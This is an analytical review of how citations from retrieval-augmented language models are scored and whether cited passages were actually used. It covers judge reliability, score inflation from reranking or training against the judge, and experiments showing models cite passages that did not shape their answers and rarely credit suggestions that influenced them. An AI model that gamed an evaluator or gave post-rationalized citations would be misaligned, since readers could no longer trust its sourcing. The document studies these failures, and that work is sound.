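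Song and colleagues publish the share of questions each system answered, which lets readers spot the extreme cases. Comparing two systems' citation scores only on the questions both answered would be fairer. For the prompted LLaMA-3-8b and GPT-4, that would leave at most 14 questions, too few to rank them.

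## How far the judges of support can be trusted

Most citation scores use a model as the judge of support, so the judge's mistakes affect the score. A judge can closely match human raters on a system's average score and still be wrong about many of the individual citations.

Bohnet and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between AutoAIS scores and their human raters' scores across systems. Within a single system, the correlation across individual questions was much lower and more variable, so they advise against relying on AutoAIS scores for individual answers.

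Even when AutoAIS correlates highly with human ratings across systems, it can overstate the differences between them. Among the eight post-hoc systems, AutoAIS ranged from 39.9 to 53.9, while the human AIS rate ranged only from 46.9 to 55.6. Two of these systems were 8.6 points apart on AutoAIS (39.9 and 48.5) but only 2.5 points apart in the human ratings (46.9 and 49.4), and the smaller difference could be due to chance.

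### Errors that cancel out

Gao and colleagues hired raters to check a random sample of 100 examples from ASQA and ELI5, with answers from three systems. The entailment model's output matched the raters' judgments on 85.1% of statements (citation recall) and 77.6% of citations (citation precision).

Two judges would often agree even if both were guessing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

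Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree if each kept its overall acceptance rate but gave its verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. In ALCE, kappa was 0.698 for citation recall and 0.525 for citation precision.

Gao and colleagues also report how often the model caught the bad cases. It rejected 82.3% of the statements that raters considered insufficiently supported, and raters agreed with 84.2% of its rejections. For citations, the figures were 75.6% and 66.1%. These numbers are enough to work out how the verdicts fell in every 100 cases, and the result reproduces both kappas to within 0.001:

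| Per 100 | Both accept | Both reject | Only the model accepts | Only the raters accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 48 | 37 | 8 | 7 |
| Citations | 51 | 27 | 9 | 14 |

(The second row adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

The model disagreed with the raters on 15 of every 100 statements. It accepted 8 that they rejected and rejected 7 that they accepted. These errors nearly cancel, so the model accepted 56 statements and the raters 55. A judge that makes many mistakes can therefore still give an accurate average. The cancelling would not help a product that used the same model to warn readers about unsupported statements, because the product would still miss 8 of the 45 unsupported statements and wrongly flag 7 of the 55 supported ones.

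For citations, the errors are less balanced. The model wrongly rejected 14 and wrongly accepted 9, so it tends to underestimate precision.

The entailment model also judges correctness on ELI5, where it checks whether an answer implies each of three reference claims. Gao and colleagues checked 120 of these verdicts by hand and found 80.0% of them right. This offers limited reassurance because most answers cover few of the claims. ChatGPT scored 12.0 on ELI5, so always answering "no" would have matched about 88% of the verdicts behind that score.

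### Partial support

Gao and colleagues blame the high number of wrongly rejected citations on the entailment model's inability to detect partial support. The model scores a partially supporting passage 0, the same as an irrelevant one, whereas the raters could accept it.

But partial support may explain fewer than half of these errors. A citation also scores 0 when the model wrongly rejects the whole statement, as it did for 7 of the 55 supported statements. If the same share of good citations (13%) belonged to such statements, this would account for about 8 of the 14 wrongly rejected citations. A judge with a grade for partial support could then correct only the other 6.

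### Language models as judges

A language model can grade support as partial if the prompt offers that option. The TREC track, which gives half a point for partial support, has compared such a judge with trained human assessors. Weighted recall divides the points by the number of sentences, while weighted precision divides them by the number of citations judged, so an uncited sentence lowers only recall.

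Weighted precision cannot penalize excessive citation in practice, although Thakur and colleagues describe it as doing so. The judges check only the first passage each sentence cites, so a system could add 19 useless citations to every sentence without lowering its score. If every sentence has at least one citation, precision and recall are identical.

For the 2024 track, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, compared the assessors with GPT-4o on answers from 45 systems. GPT-4o received one sentence and one passage at a time and returned a label without an explanation. On 22 topics, the assessors worked without seeing its labels. The table shows how the 6,742 pairs of labels were distributed:

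| Assessor's label | GPT-4o: no support | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 13.7% | 15.1% | 5.9% |
| Partial support | 2.8% | 11.9% | 9.8% |
| Full support | 1.5% | 8.9% | 30.4% |

GPT-4o and the assessor gave the same label in 56% of cases, which works out to a kappa of about 0.33. GPT-4o was more lenient in 31% of cases and stricter in 13%. The most common disagreement was that GPT-4o chose partial support where the assessor found none. Thakur and colleagues found that it sometimes did this when the passage shared the sentence's theme but supported nothing in it. GPT-4o therefore reports partial support too often, whereas the entailment model cannot detect it at all.

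Merging "partial" and "no support" makes GPT-4o's figures easier to compare with ALCE's. Agreement rises to 74% and kappa to about 0.47, still well below the 85.1% and 0.698 of ALCE's much smaller entailment model. The gap does not show that GPT-4o is the worse judge, because the TREC questions were broad and partly subjective, the passages came from the open web, and different people supplied the human labels.

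Averaging again hides most of the disagreement. Kendall's tau measures how similarly two judges rank a set of systems or answers, as the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For whole systems, tau was 0.884 for weighted precision and 0.892 for weighted recall, so the judges ordered only 5% to 6% of pairs differently. For individual answers, across all topics and systems, it was 0.470 and 0.539, so they ordered roughly a quarter of the pairs differently.

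On another 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. Exact agreement rose to 72%, but this is poor evidence that GPT-4o was right more often, since people tend to go along with a suggested answer. The assessors still overruled some clear errors. In 6.3% of cases, the assessor found no support where GPT-4o had suggested full support, slightly more than the 5.9% on the other topics. Tau for whole systems was lower, at 0.792 and 0.822. One likely reason is that each system's average covered fewer topics, so less of the noise cancelled out.

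### The 2025 results

In 2025 the track used an open model, GPT-OSS 120B, as the automatic judge. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that it is a reliable substitute for assessors when ranking whole systems. Their tables list scores from the model and the assessors on 17 topics, and the weighted recall scores imply a tau of roughly 0.84 across all systems.

Agreement is weaker among the better systems, where comparisons matter most. Among the 40 systems that the assessors scored highest on weighted recall, the two judges disagree on the order of about one pair in eight (a tau of about 0.74). The very weak systems raise overall agreement because any judge can tell them from the rest.

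The automatic judge also scored these 40 systems an average of 14 points higher than the assessors did. The gap ranged from 4 to 31 points, so subtracting a constant would not correct it. For example, the automatic judge gave two systems almost the same score, 79.2 and 79.3, while the assessors gave them 74.8 and 48.4.

### Human judges also make mistakes

Treating the assessors as correct may understate the accuracy of the automatic judges. Thakur and colleagues sampled 537 cases in which the assessor and GPT-4o disagreed and had another person judge them from scratch. On the topics where the assessors had not seen GPT-4o's labels, this person agreed with GPT-4o in 51% of the cases and with the assessor in 31%. On the other topics, the figures were 52% and 37%.

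Some of the assessors' errors came from careless reading. They missed supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage, or accepted a sentence that the passage did not support, perhaps because they already knew it was true. In one example from Thakur and colleagues, the assessor gave full support to the claim that Taylor Swift's relationships with men closer to her age, such as Joe Jonas, were less troubled. The published extract of the passage, however, is only about her relationship with Jake Gyllenhaal. GPT-4o's label of partial support seems more accurate.

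GPT-4o also made mistakes. It treated "police" and "security specialists" as the same thing and sometimes overlooked claims at the end of a sentence, which led it to judge support to be full too readily.

Thakur and colleagues take the re-judging results as a sign that language models can be a reliable alternative to human judges, but the evidence is mixed. The sample contains only cases where GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed, so it does not show how often they agreed on a wrong label. Even assuming the extra judge would have accepted every label on which the first two agreed, the extra judge would have matched GPT-4o in about 78% of all cases and the assessor in about 70%. The extra judge was also more lenient than either, choosing full support for half of the sample, whereas GPT-4o chose partial support for about half and the assessors chose no support for 47%. With only one extra judge,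 it is hard to tell whether GPT-4o was more accurate than the assessors or just more lenient.

A second language model would not resolve the disagreements between GPT-4o and the assessors. Llama-3.1 405B, given the same prompt and those disagreements, had a kappa of 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors on the topics judged from scratch. The two models seem to share tendencies, including a preference for partial support, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

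### Should the judge look beyond the cited passage?

Xu and colleagues argue that even a perfect entailment model would judge citations poorly, because it is given only the passages that the system cited. Suppose a system explains inertia and cites the script of a science-fiction film, although a physics text was among the retrieved passages. The citation gets a full score if the script states the idea correctly. A citation that supports only part of a statement gets a precision of 0, even if no better source was available and even though it helps the reader more than no citation.

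Their alternative, *CiteEval*, asks raters how they would improve the citations. For each statement that draws on the retrieved passages, raters can delete a citation that is misleading, of poor quality or redundant, or add one to supply missing evidence, refine the support or provide a more credible source. They then rate the statement's citations from 1 to 5. Three people judged each response independently. Their ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.774, a measure of agreement similar to kappa that can handle graded ratings and more than two raters.

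The automatic version, CiteEval-Auto, uses GPT-4o to follow the same steps. It sets aside statements that don't come from the retrieved passages, proposes edits to the citations and rates each statement in the light of those edits. A second method calculates the rating from the edits with a formula:

$$\text{rating} = b + \sum_{k} d_k \cdot \frac{\text{number of edits of type } k}{\text{total number of edits}}$$

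Leaving a citation as it is counts as a type of edit. Xu and colleagues fitted the constant *b* and the weights *d* to human ratings of 200 responses. Missing citations lowered the ratings more than unnecessary ones, which fits Gao and colleagues' view that recall matters more than precision. The final score combines both methods.

Xu and colleagues then tested the judges on 1,000 other responses. These are the correlations with the human ratings:

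| Automatic judge | Single statements | Whole responses |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model, citation recall | 0.409 | 0.223 |
| GPT-4o checking support, citation recall | 0.607 | 0.526 |
| CiteEval-Auto | 0.731 | 0.668 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight line explains. On single statements, this share is about 17% for the entailment model and 53% for CiteEval-Auto, so almost half of the variation is unexplained even for the better judge.

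GPT-4o also did much better than the entailment model when it only checked support, so part of the improvement comes from using a stronger model. The definition of a good citation matters too. The human raters considered credibility and redundancy, which a support check ignores, and CiteEval-Auto follows their guidelines. The entailment model's low correlation therefore does not contradict ALCE's kappa of 0.698, for which raters judged support, as the model was trained to do.

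The entailment model did worse on whole responses than on single statements, which is surprising because averaging usually helps. A likely reason is that ALCE's recall penalises uncited statements that *CiteEval* leaves out, such as a repetition of the question. CiteEval-Auto lost much of its correlation with the raters when Xu and colleagues removed the step that identifies these statements.

CiteEval-Auto's lead calls for caution for two reasons. First, GPT-4o judged responses that were partly written by GPT-4o itself and GPT-4o-mini, and a model may score text like its own more highly. Second, 62% of the human ratings were the maximum of 5, so the correlations depend heavily on how each judge scores the minority of citations that people rated lower.

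CiteEval-Auto is probably better for judging whether a system cited the best of its available sources. But an outside auditor often can't see the passages that a commercial product retrieved and did not cite. A plain support check needs only the answer and its citations.

### Choosing answers by the judge's score

All these agreement figures come from answers that developers did not choose by the judge's verdict, except for one of ALCE's three systems. That system is the version of ChatGPT that kept the best of four answers by automatic citation recall, a method Gao and colleagues call reranking. They had raters check the answers with and without this step:

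| Answers (2023) | Automatic citation recall | Raters' citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| ASQA, ordinary | 75.3 | 74.7 |
| ASQA, reranked | 83.9 | 79.3 |
| ELI5, ordinary | 52.8 | 50.8 |
| ELI5, reranked | 63.0 | 59.7 |

Without reranking, the model and the raters gave the answers nearly the same score on ASQA. With reranking, the model's score rose by 8.6 points and the raters' score by 4.6. On ELI5 the gains were 10.2 and 8.9. Reranking therefore seems to have improved the citations, but by less than the model's scores indicate, especially on ASQA.

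The gap arises because choosing the highest score favours both good answers and answers that the judge overrates. In the table of verdicts on statements, the entailment model accepted 56 of every 100 statements, and raters accepted 48 of those 56. Suppose the judge makes errors at these rates, and a system writes four independent one-sentence answers to each question and returns one that the judge accepts, if there is one. At least one of the four would pass for 96% of questions, so the automatic score would rise from 56 to 96, but raters would accept only about 83% of the returned answers.

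With more attempts, the automatic score would approach 100, but the raters' score could not rise above 86, the share of accepted statements that are really supported. In practice, a model's attempts at the same question resemble each other, so both scores rise less.

Bohnet and colleagues saw the same pattern when they used AutoAIS to choose the passage to cite from the 50 retrieved. The best post-hoc system kept its answers and changed only its citations, and its human AIS rate rose from 55.6 to 59.0. The rate for the best retrieve-then-read system rose from 65.5 to 71.4. Human raters measured both gains, so neither depends on AutoAIS being right. But both systems had lower human AIS rates than their AutoAIS scores would predict from the other systems' results, so those scores would have overstated their quality. Bohnet and colleagues left the scores out of their results and ask other researchers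 to keep a judge's use inside a system separate from its use in evaluation.

That separation is hard to maintain when the judge's prompts are public. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a report-writing system that could run each draft sentence through the evaluator's own citation check and discard the sentences that failed. The paper found that a system with this kind of inside knowledge can get near-perfect automatic scores. Developers may also gain such an advantage unintentionally, by building their system on the same model as the judge or writing a similar prompt.

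Dietz and colleagues also describe an earlier test of a judge that rates document relevance. Its tau with human rankings was 0.89 on ordinary systems, but fell to 0.63 once systems included parts of the judge, and to 0.38 among the top ten. A judge validated on last year's systems may therefore be much less reliable on systems built with its help.

An experiment in *CiteEval* has the same weakness. Over several rounds, CiteEval-Auto proposed changes to a response's citations, a program made them, and CiteEval-Auto rated the result. The ratings rose for every model. Some of the changes were probably real improvements, but only human ratings of the edited responses could show how many, because CiteEval-Auto was rating its own suggestions.

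### Training on the judge's score

Reranking can only choose among answers that a model already writes, but training changes what it writes, so a model rewarded for passing a support check could learn which kinds of sentence pass. It could learn useful habits, such as citing the right passage or leaving out a detail that no source contains. It could also learn to exploit the judge's errors, for example by putting an unsupported claim at the end of a sentence, where GPT-4o tends to miss it.

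*A3* (2025) reports that a trained 7-billion-parameter model reached a citation recall of 84.4 and a citation precision of 87.0 on ASQA. GPT-4's best scores in ALCE's 2023 tests were 73.0 and 76.5. So a small trained model can beat a much larger one from 2023 on these measures, but its citations may not be better by the same margin, and it may not beat a current large model.

ALCE's results show how citation recall can be inflated when the same entailment model is used to choose answers and to score them. In the full test on ASQA, reranking raised ChatGPT's automatic citation recall from 73.6 to 84.8, slightly above the *A3* model's, without changing ChatGPT. In the sample that raters checked, the reranked answers scored 83.9 automatically and 79.3 with raters. Using the same entailment model to choose training examples or give rewards could inflate a model's score in the same way, and perhaps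 by more.

### How to check that a gain is real

The most direct test is to have people judge answers from before and after the training without knowing which are which. If raters accept about 75% of statements from one version and 80% from the other, each version needs roughly 560 rated statements before the difference is twice its standard error. That assumes the statements are independent, and statements from the same answer usually aren't, so the real number is higher. ALCE's sample of 100 examples was probably too small to establish the 4.6-point gain on ASQA by itself.

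A cheaper method is to have people check a smaller sample and use it to correct the automatic score. If the judge accepts a share *t* of the supported statements and a share *f* of the unsupported ones, then:

$$\text{true share supported} = \frac{\text{automatic score} - f}{t - f}$$

The error rates must come from the new system's own answers because they differ between systems and datasets. In ALCE's pooled sample, *t* was about 0.87 and *f* about 0.18. These rates would correct the score of the reranked ASQA answers from 83.9 up to about 95, but raters put it at 79.3. Selecting answers, as reranking does, also raises the share of overrated answers among those kept.

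Developers can also use one judge for training and another for evaluation. The agreement between GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 405B suggests that two large language models may be too similar for this, so an entailment model and a language model would probably make a better pair. Dietz and colleagues recommend using varied evaluation methods and keeping elements such as the prompts secret from developers.

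The other scores can show whether a gain in citation quality came from saying less or copying more. When Gao and colleagues reranked ChatGPT's answers on ASQA, citation recall rose while answer recall barely moved (40.4 to 40.2) and the answers stayed about 40 words long, so the gain did not come from leaving things out. By contrast, the Qwen-3-8b model that Sim and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning gained citation quality but lost almost 16 points of correctness. Even if raters confirmed every citation, much of that gain would have come from answering less of the question.

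## Whether the cited passage was actually used

Researchers use "faithful" in two ways. An answer is faithful to a source if the source supports it, while a citation is faithful if it shows where the answer came from. A source can support an answer that didn't come from it, because the model may have learned the same fact in training.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) separates corroborative sources, which contain the same information as an answer, from contributive sources, which helped to cause it. It looks for contributive sources in a model's training data, while *ContextCite* (2024) looks for them in the prompt. If a model misreads a passage and writes something false, a search for contributive sources would find that passage, while a search for corroborative sources may find nothing.

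Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, set three conditions for a faithful citation:

- The system retrieved the passage as context for the answer.
- The passage supports the statement.
- The passage had a causal effect on the statement.

In their example, a model answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany. One passage gives Berlin as the capital, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model took its answer from the passage on the capital, citing that passage is faithful. If the answer came from its training and the model chose the passage because it agreed, the citation is post-rationalized, although the reply is the same. The model might also cite the nightlife passage because the word "Berlin" appears in it, and that citation would be both post-rationalized and wrong.

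A misread passage adds a fourth case:

| | Passage influenced the answer | Passage did not influence the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Passage supports the answer | "Berlin", taken from the passage on the capital | "Berlin", known from training, citing the passage on the capital |
| Passage does not support the answer | "Bonn", after misreading a passage on the former capital of West Germany | "Berlin", known from training, citing the nightlife passage |

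Citation recall and precision distinguish the rows of this table but not the columns.

### From good scores to use of the source

We can infer from high citation recall and precision that a system based its answers on its sources only if we assume three things: that the judge of support is right, that the model had the cited passages when it wrote, and that any statement supported by a passage the model had must come from that passage.

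The automatic judge of whether a passage supports a statement is roughly accurate on average, but not for single citations. When the passages are in the prompt, the model has them before it answers. In post-hoc citation, passages are attached after the answer is written, so the model can't have used them, yet closed-book ChatGPT still got some citation recall on ASQA this way.

A passage that supports an answer is not necessarily where the system got it, even when the passage is in the prompt. Suppose one system takes its answer from a passage on Germany's capital, while another already knows the answer and looks for a passage that matches. Both write "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and cite the same passage. Citation recall and precision are calculated only from the statements and the text of the cited passages, so the two systems get identical scores. A better judge would not help, because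 it would receive the same input for both. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* points out that corroborative sources remain valid if a different model produces the same output.

ChatGPT's citation recall on ASQA was much higher with passages in the prompt, so high recall is some evidence that the passages influenced the text. But they may have influenced only the wording or the choice of details, and the score does not show which citations are faithful.

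The reverse inference partly holds, because support is one of the conditions for faithfulness. Suppose every statement has exactly one citation. If *r* is 1 when the passage supports the statement and *u* is 1 when the passage influenced it, then:

$$\text{faithful share} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i u_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i = \text{citation recall}$$

If citation recall is 70%, the share of statements with faithful citations could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 70%, apart from errors by the judge. A recall of 20% means that few statements can have faithful citations, but even a recall of 95% doesn't show that many do.

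Wallat and colleagues' definition of a faithful citation requires the passage to support the statement, which is harder to apply to statements with several citations. A sentence that combines two sources would have no faithful citation unless the evaluator judged the passages together.

### Planting words in another passage

If a model cites the passage it used, adding a few stray words to a different passage should not change the citation as long as the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues tested this with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write cited answers. They gave it five passages for each question from Natural Questions. They then copied a cited phrase from its answer, typically two to four tokens long (such as "Emperor penguin"), to the end of another passage and asked the question again.

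| Passage that received the phrase | Share of cases in which Command R+ cited it (2024) |
|---|---|
| Random | 12% |
| Relevant, but not cited before | 57% |
| Cited before for something else | 55% |

These shares cover only cases in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time. The paper's abstract gives the highest figure as up to 57% of citations, but that figure is a share of the cases with a planted phrase and does not show how often the model's ordinary citations are post-rationalized.

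The difference between 12% and 57% suggests that Command R+ did more than match strings, because the same kind of phrase had a much larger effect in a passage that was already relevant. The prompt format may also have contributed. The model followed Cohere's template, first predicting which passages to cite, then writing the answer without citations, and then writing it again with citations. A model that adds citations to a finished text may depend more on matching words than one that writes the text and citations together.

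### Adding a control

A planted passage might have earned a citation anyway, so the raw rates need a comparison. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran the same prompt with and without the planted words and subtracted one citation rate from the other:

$$\text{effect of planting} = P(\text{cited} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cited} \mid \text{words not planted})$$

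They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and required one citation per sentence. From each cited sentence they took the four consecutive words with the most letters and added them to the end of another passage. They then found the closest matching sentence in the new answer and checked whether it cited the altered passage.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited that summary, although the article on Ledger was still in the prompt.

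These are the effects of planting, in percentage points:

| Dataset (2026) | Relevant, uncited passage | Random passage |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 10.8 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 4.4 |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 7.6 |
| RAGTruth (web text) | 2.9 | 2.1 |

For relevant, uncited passages, the control rate is zero by design. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and the model always picks its most likely next token, so it gives its original answer again. For random passages, the control rate was 0.2%, so almost all of the effect also came from the planted words.

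The control made a much bigger difference for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. Without planting, the model cited these in 100% of cases, because the researchers had selected them for being cited. Planting lowered the rate to between 79% and 90%, which would look like very frequent post-rationalization without the control. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, the effect of planting was 10.6 to 19.7 points.

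The 55% for Command R+ comes from the same type of passage. That test looked for citations attached to the original statement, so this artefact may not affect it. However, the test had no control.

The rates for relevant passages are much lower than the 57% for Command R+. Khan and Bhuyan included cases in which the words did not reappear, but this explains little of the gap. In the control runs, the four words reappeared in at least 60% of answers, so counting only those answers would raise the 14.0% on Natural Questions to about 23% at most. The rest of the difference must come from the models, the prompts and the planted words. The low rate on RAGTruth shows that the choice of questions and passages matters too, so none of these figures is a fixed property of a model.

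### Agents trained to find correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan ran the same test on three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. The agents' developers trained all three from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that mainly rewards a correct final answer. The reward does not depend on whether the model cites the passage it used.

The training did not help. Search-R1 and ReSearch differed from the original model by −1.6 to +4.3 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. R-Search followed the planted words more often than the original model on all four datasets, but the difference was significant only on RAGTruth, where its rate was 5.9% and the original model's was 2.9%.

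The study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points. That is half of the original model's rate on Natural Questions and more than its rate on RAGTruth, so the study could have missed a moderate improvement. The agents also received five fixed passages instead of running their own searches, which made the comparison fair but left out the task they had trained for.

Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalising a model during training whenever its citation follows planted words. This would probably teach the model to ignore stray phrases at the end of a passage, but it could learn to do that without citing the passages it used.

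### What a moved citation shows

Planting an answer in a passage can make it a partial or even a good source. Adding "on 16 November 2001" to a passage about the British release of the first Harry Potter film would give a reader the evidence they need, so citing it would be reasonable. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model might just be following the instruction to answer from the passages, but they did not check by hand how often this explains the result. It could also help explain why Command R+ cited altered relevant passages much more often than random ones, since a relevant passage may lack only a name or a date.

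This objection doesn't apply to every case. "Heath Ledger plays the" ends before naming a role, so the cartoon summary still doesn't support the answer. An evaluator could separate these cases by running a support check on the altered passages and counting only citations to passages that still fail.

A moved citation would still not prove that the answer came from memory. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the right article both times and attached the wrong number the second time. Wallat and colleagues concede that their test assumes the added words do not change how the model reaches its answer, which an outside observer cannot confirm.

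Planting rates are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. A citation that moved may have been faithful before the planting, and one that stayed may point to a passage that the model never needed. Khan and Bhuyan go too far when they conclude that roughly one citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions is unfaithful. Their result does show that a few matching words can sometimes change which passage a model cites, even when the original passage is still available.

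### Altering the fact in the passages

A more direct test of where an answer comes from is to change the relevant fact in the passages and see whether the answer changes too. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, did this with dates and other numbers in ASQA. If a number appeared in both the answer and the passages, they replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. An answer with the false number came from the passages, and an answer with the original number came from the model's memory. They discarded most answers that contained both numbers or neither.

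For example, when the date of the first iPhone was changed in the passages, Qwen2.5-7B replied that Apple had released it on June 29, 1967, so it was following the passages. When the founding date of the Seljuk Empire was changed to 1866, the same model still gave the correct date, 1037, and cited two passages.

| Model (2026) | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
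|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four larger models cited passages about as often for claims from memory as for claims from the passages, so a citation from these models is almost no evidence of where a claim came from.

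The share of claims from memory depends heavily on the details of the test. In an early version, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could still get "2016" from a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Fixing this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. The rate also varied with the size of the date change. For the same model, it was 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years off and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. Rejecting an absurd date is good judgment, so the test partly measures resistance to false information.

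In about a quarter of its records, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false date but noted that it might be wrong. For example, when the passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, it gave that year but added that the dates seemed too high and might be a mistake. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the share of answers from memory from 13.3% to 20.0%.

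### Two meanings of "used"

A model that follows an altered passage may still have been able to answer without the original. When Abbas and colleagues removed all the passages, Qwen2.5-7B still produced the right number for 220 of 425 claims. When given altered passages, it followed them for 191 of those 220.

So the share of claims that did not depend on the passages is 8% if we test whether the model keeps its answer when the passage is changed, and 52% if we test whether it could answer without any passage. Both figures are correct, because when memory and a passage agree, either may be enough for the answer, and there may be no single source to credit. Wallat and colleagues allow for this in their test, which requires that changing the relevant fact alter either the answer or the way the model reaches it. A model that answers from memory once the passage is removed could therefore have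 cited the passage faithfully before.

This overlap also makes post-rationalization hard to detect without changing the passages. Abbas and colleagues scored ten methods by how often each rated a claim from memory as more suspicious than a claim from the passages. The best methods, which compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages, averaged 0.79, where guessing gives 0.5. But this comparison mainly measures whether the model already knew the number, and at every setting, no more than 45% of the flagged claims actually came from memory.

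An entailment model averaged 0.51, no better than guessing. Abbas and colleagues had replaced the true number in every passage, so the claims from memory no longer had support. A good judge should have detected that a passage giving the year 1866 does not support the year 1037. The result therefore shows that the entailment model misses wrong numbers. Abbas and colleagues instead attribute it to post-rationalized citations really supporting their claims, which is true of ordinary passages, as the Berlin example shows, but not of these altered ones. The separate argument from identical outputs shows that even a perfect judge cannot detect post-rationalization.

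### Removing cited evidence

Deleting a cited source tests whether the answer needed it. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz, 2026) tested systems that search a knowledge graph, a network of entities and the relations between them. It used 25 questions that the underlying 119-billion-parameter model could not answer from memory.

Removing the cited entities changed 68% to 80% of the answers, depending on the system. Removing the same amount of uncited material at random changed 31% to 53%, so a changed answer alone is weak evidence that the system used the cited entities. The difference between the two kinds of removal was 27 to 45 percentage points. Accuracy fell by about half when the cited entities were removed but stayed roughly the same after random removal, so the citations pointed to evidence that affected the answers.

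The citations were also incomplete. When Terrenzi and colleagues left only the cited entities in the graph, one agent's accuracy fell from 72% to 24%. Its answers depended on material that it visited but did not cite, or on the links that led it to the evidence. A system's citations can therefore be faithful and still leave out much of what influenced its answer. The test had only 25 questions, so each one changes accuracy by 4 percentage points and the figures are rough.

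Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, describe a similar gap in a single example, where one of the cited sources had little influence and seven uncited ones changed the output. This is weak evidence, because they set their threshold so that about half of the sources in any example count as influential.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal values can study what makes it cite. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B twice on each question, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which values changed whether the model added a citation.

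Whether the model cited a document depended heavily on whether the entity in the question also appeared in that document. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", the model's representation of the word "Uganda" in the question carried a signal that the document had mentioned it. The representation of the answer was not among the most important factors. Van Dort and Heuss could add most missing citations by amplifying certain components, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct.

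They suggest that citing may run in parallel with answering instead of following from it, which would explain how a few planted words can change a citation without changing the answer. But they did not trace how the model produces its answers, so the two processes may overlap more than they suggest. The main analysis also used only one model and gave it one document at a time, so it is evidence about whether the model cites, but not about how it chooses between several passages.

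In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) asked four models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, whether each answer they had just given came from the document or from their own knowledge. Removing or replacing a model's stored record of the document after it had answered never changed its report. The researchers then replaced the stored record of the question and answer with one from a run that had used a different document. Although the question and answer were worded identically in both runs, the report always switched to match the other run. The models evidently based their reports on a trace left over from answering, rather than on rereading the document.

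This trace does not show whether the model used the document. A model given the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" reports the document as its source, but it would have answered "Paris" without it. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that the trace may record only that relevant evidence was available. The same could be true of the signal on the word "Uganda".

Other methods use the model's internal signals to choose citations. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) reports high agreement between its method's choices and human annotations. But annotators cannot see what a model relied on, so this agreement shows that the chosen passages look like good sources but doesn't show that the model used them.

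### Evidence on the frontier models of 2026

The planting tests covered Command R+ and 7-billion-parameter models, and the altered-passage test covered models with up to 14 billion parameters. Both tests require only editing the prompt, so they would also work on commercial models whose internals are hidden.

The closest evidence for current frontier models is about suggestions from users rather than retrieved passages. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven frontier models questions with a suggested answer and asked them to end each reply by naming any information the reply depended on. A suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present, but in at most one of four attempts when it was absent.

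| Model (2026) | Credited influential suggestions | Credited suggestions that had no influence | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of influential suggestions that the model credited and the share of non-influential suggestions that it did not credit, so guessing gives 0.50. All eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Most of them rarely credited a suggestion that had changed their answer.

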